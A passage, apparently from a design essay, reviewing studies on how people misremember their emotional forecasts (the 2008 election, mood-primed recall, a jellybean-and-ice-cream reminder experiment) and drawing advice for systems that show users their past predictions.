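Before the 2008 presidential election, supporters of John McCain predicted how happy they would be about the result a week later if Barack Obama won. Their average was 1.89 on a nine-point scale. A week after Obama's victory, the 73 McCain supporters rated their happiness at 2.73, and they remembered having predicted 2.44. Their memory had hidden about two-thirds of the error. (Both questions named the election result, so this is also some evidence against the view that people forecast accurately when the question is specific, although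 Levine and colleagues found no such error among McCain supporters just after the same election.)

People seem to infer what they predicted partly from how they feel now. In another of the experiments, 52 students tried to remember how happy they had expected to be if Obama won the Democratic nomination. Those listening to cheerful Mozart remembered expecting more happiness than those listening to sombre Mahler (6.75 against 5.54). The result is only borderline significant, but it fits the election study.

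If the system asks a user how accurate her past predictions were, she will probably overrate them, because she remembers them as closer to the truth than they were. A designer who wants to know whether she forecasts well therefore needs a record of her predictions made at the time.

To test whether such a record helps, Meyvis and colleagues had 53 students predict how much they would enjoy a jellybean of a middling flavour after eating their favourite flavour, and after eating their least favourite. The students expected the order to make a difference of 34.5 points, but when they ate the jellybeans about a month later, it made a difference of only 8.9. The researchers then showed some of the students their original predictions and asked all of them to make the same kind of prediction about ice cream. Those who had seen their old predictions expected an effect 31.8 points smaller than they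 had for jellybeans, while the others expected one only 11.9 points smaller.

This comparison exaggerates the benefit. A calculation from the published averages shows that the group that saw its old forecasts had made more extreme ones to begin with, about 41 points against 30, so its forecasts had more room to drop. For ice cream, that group predicted about 9 points and the other group about 18. Seeing the old forecasts may still have halved the expected effect, a large change for so simple an intervention, but only 22 students saw them. Nobody then ate any ice cream, so the experiment shows that the reminder changed the next forecast, but not that the forecast became more accurate.

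Reminding a user of a wrong forecast could make her later forecasts worse if the miss was just bad luck. If she expected to love a concert and got food poisoning, comparing her forecast with the outcome teaches her nothing useful. The system should wait until it has several forecasts of the same kind and show how they turned out together. Meyvis and colleagues also suspect that reminders matter less when someone repeats exactly the same experience, because a forecast she misremembers as closer to what happened is then a better basis for her next forecast than the one she actually made.

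When a system checks a user's forecast, it should ask how she feels before showing her the forecast, or she may adjust her answer to match. It should also word the question the same way both times she answers it, so that a change in wording doesn't look like an error in her forecast.

A system can show a user her past forecasts even if it predicts no better than she does, and she can still decide that her last three holidays, for example, were unusual. If the system also makes predictions, it should show its past errors beside hers so that she can judge how much weight to give its predictions.
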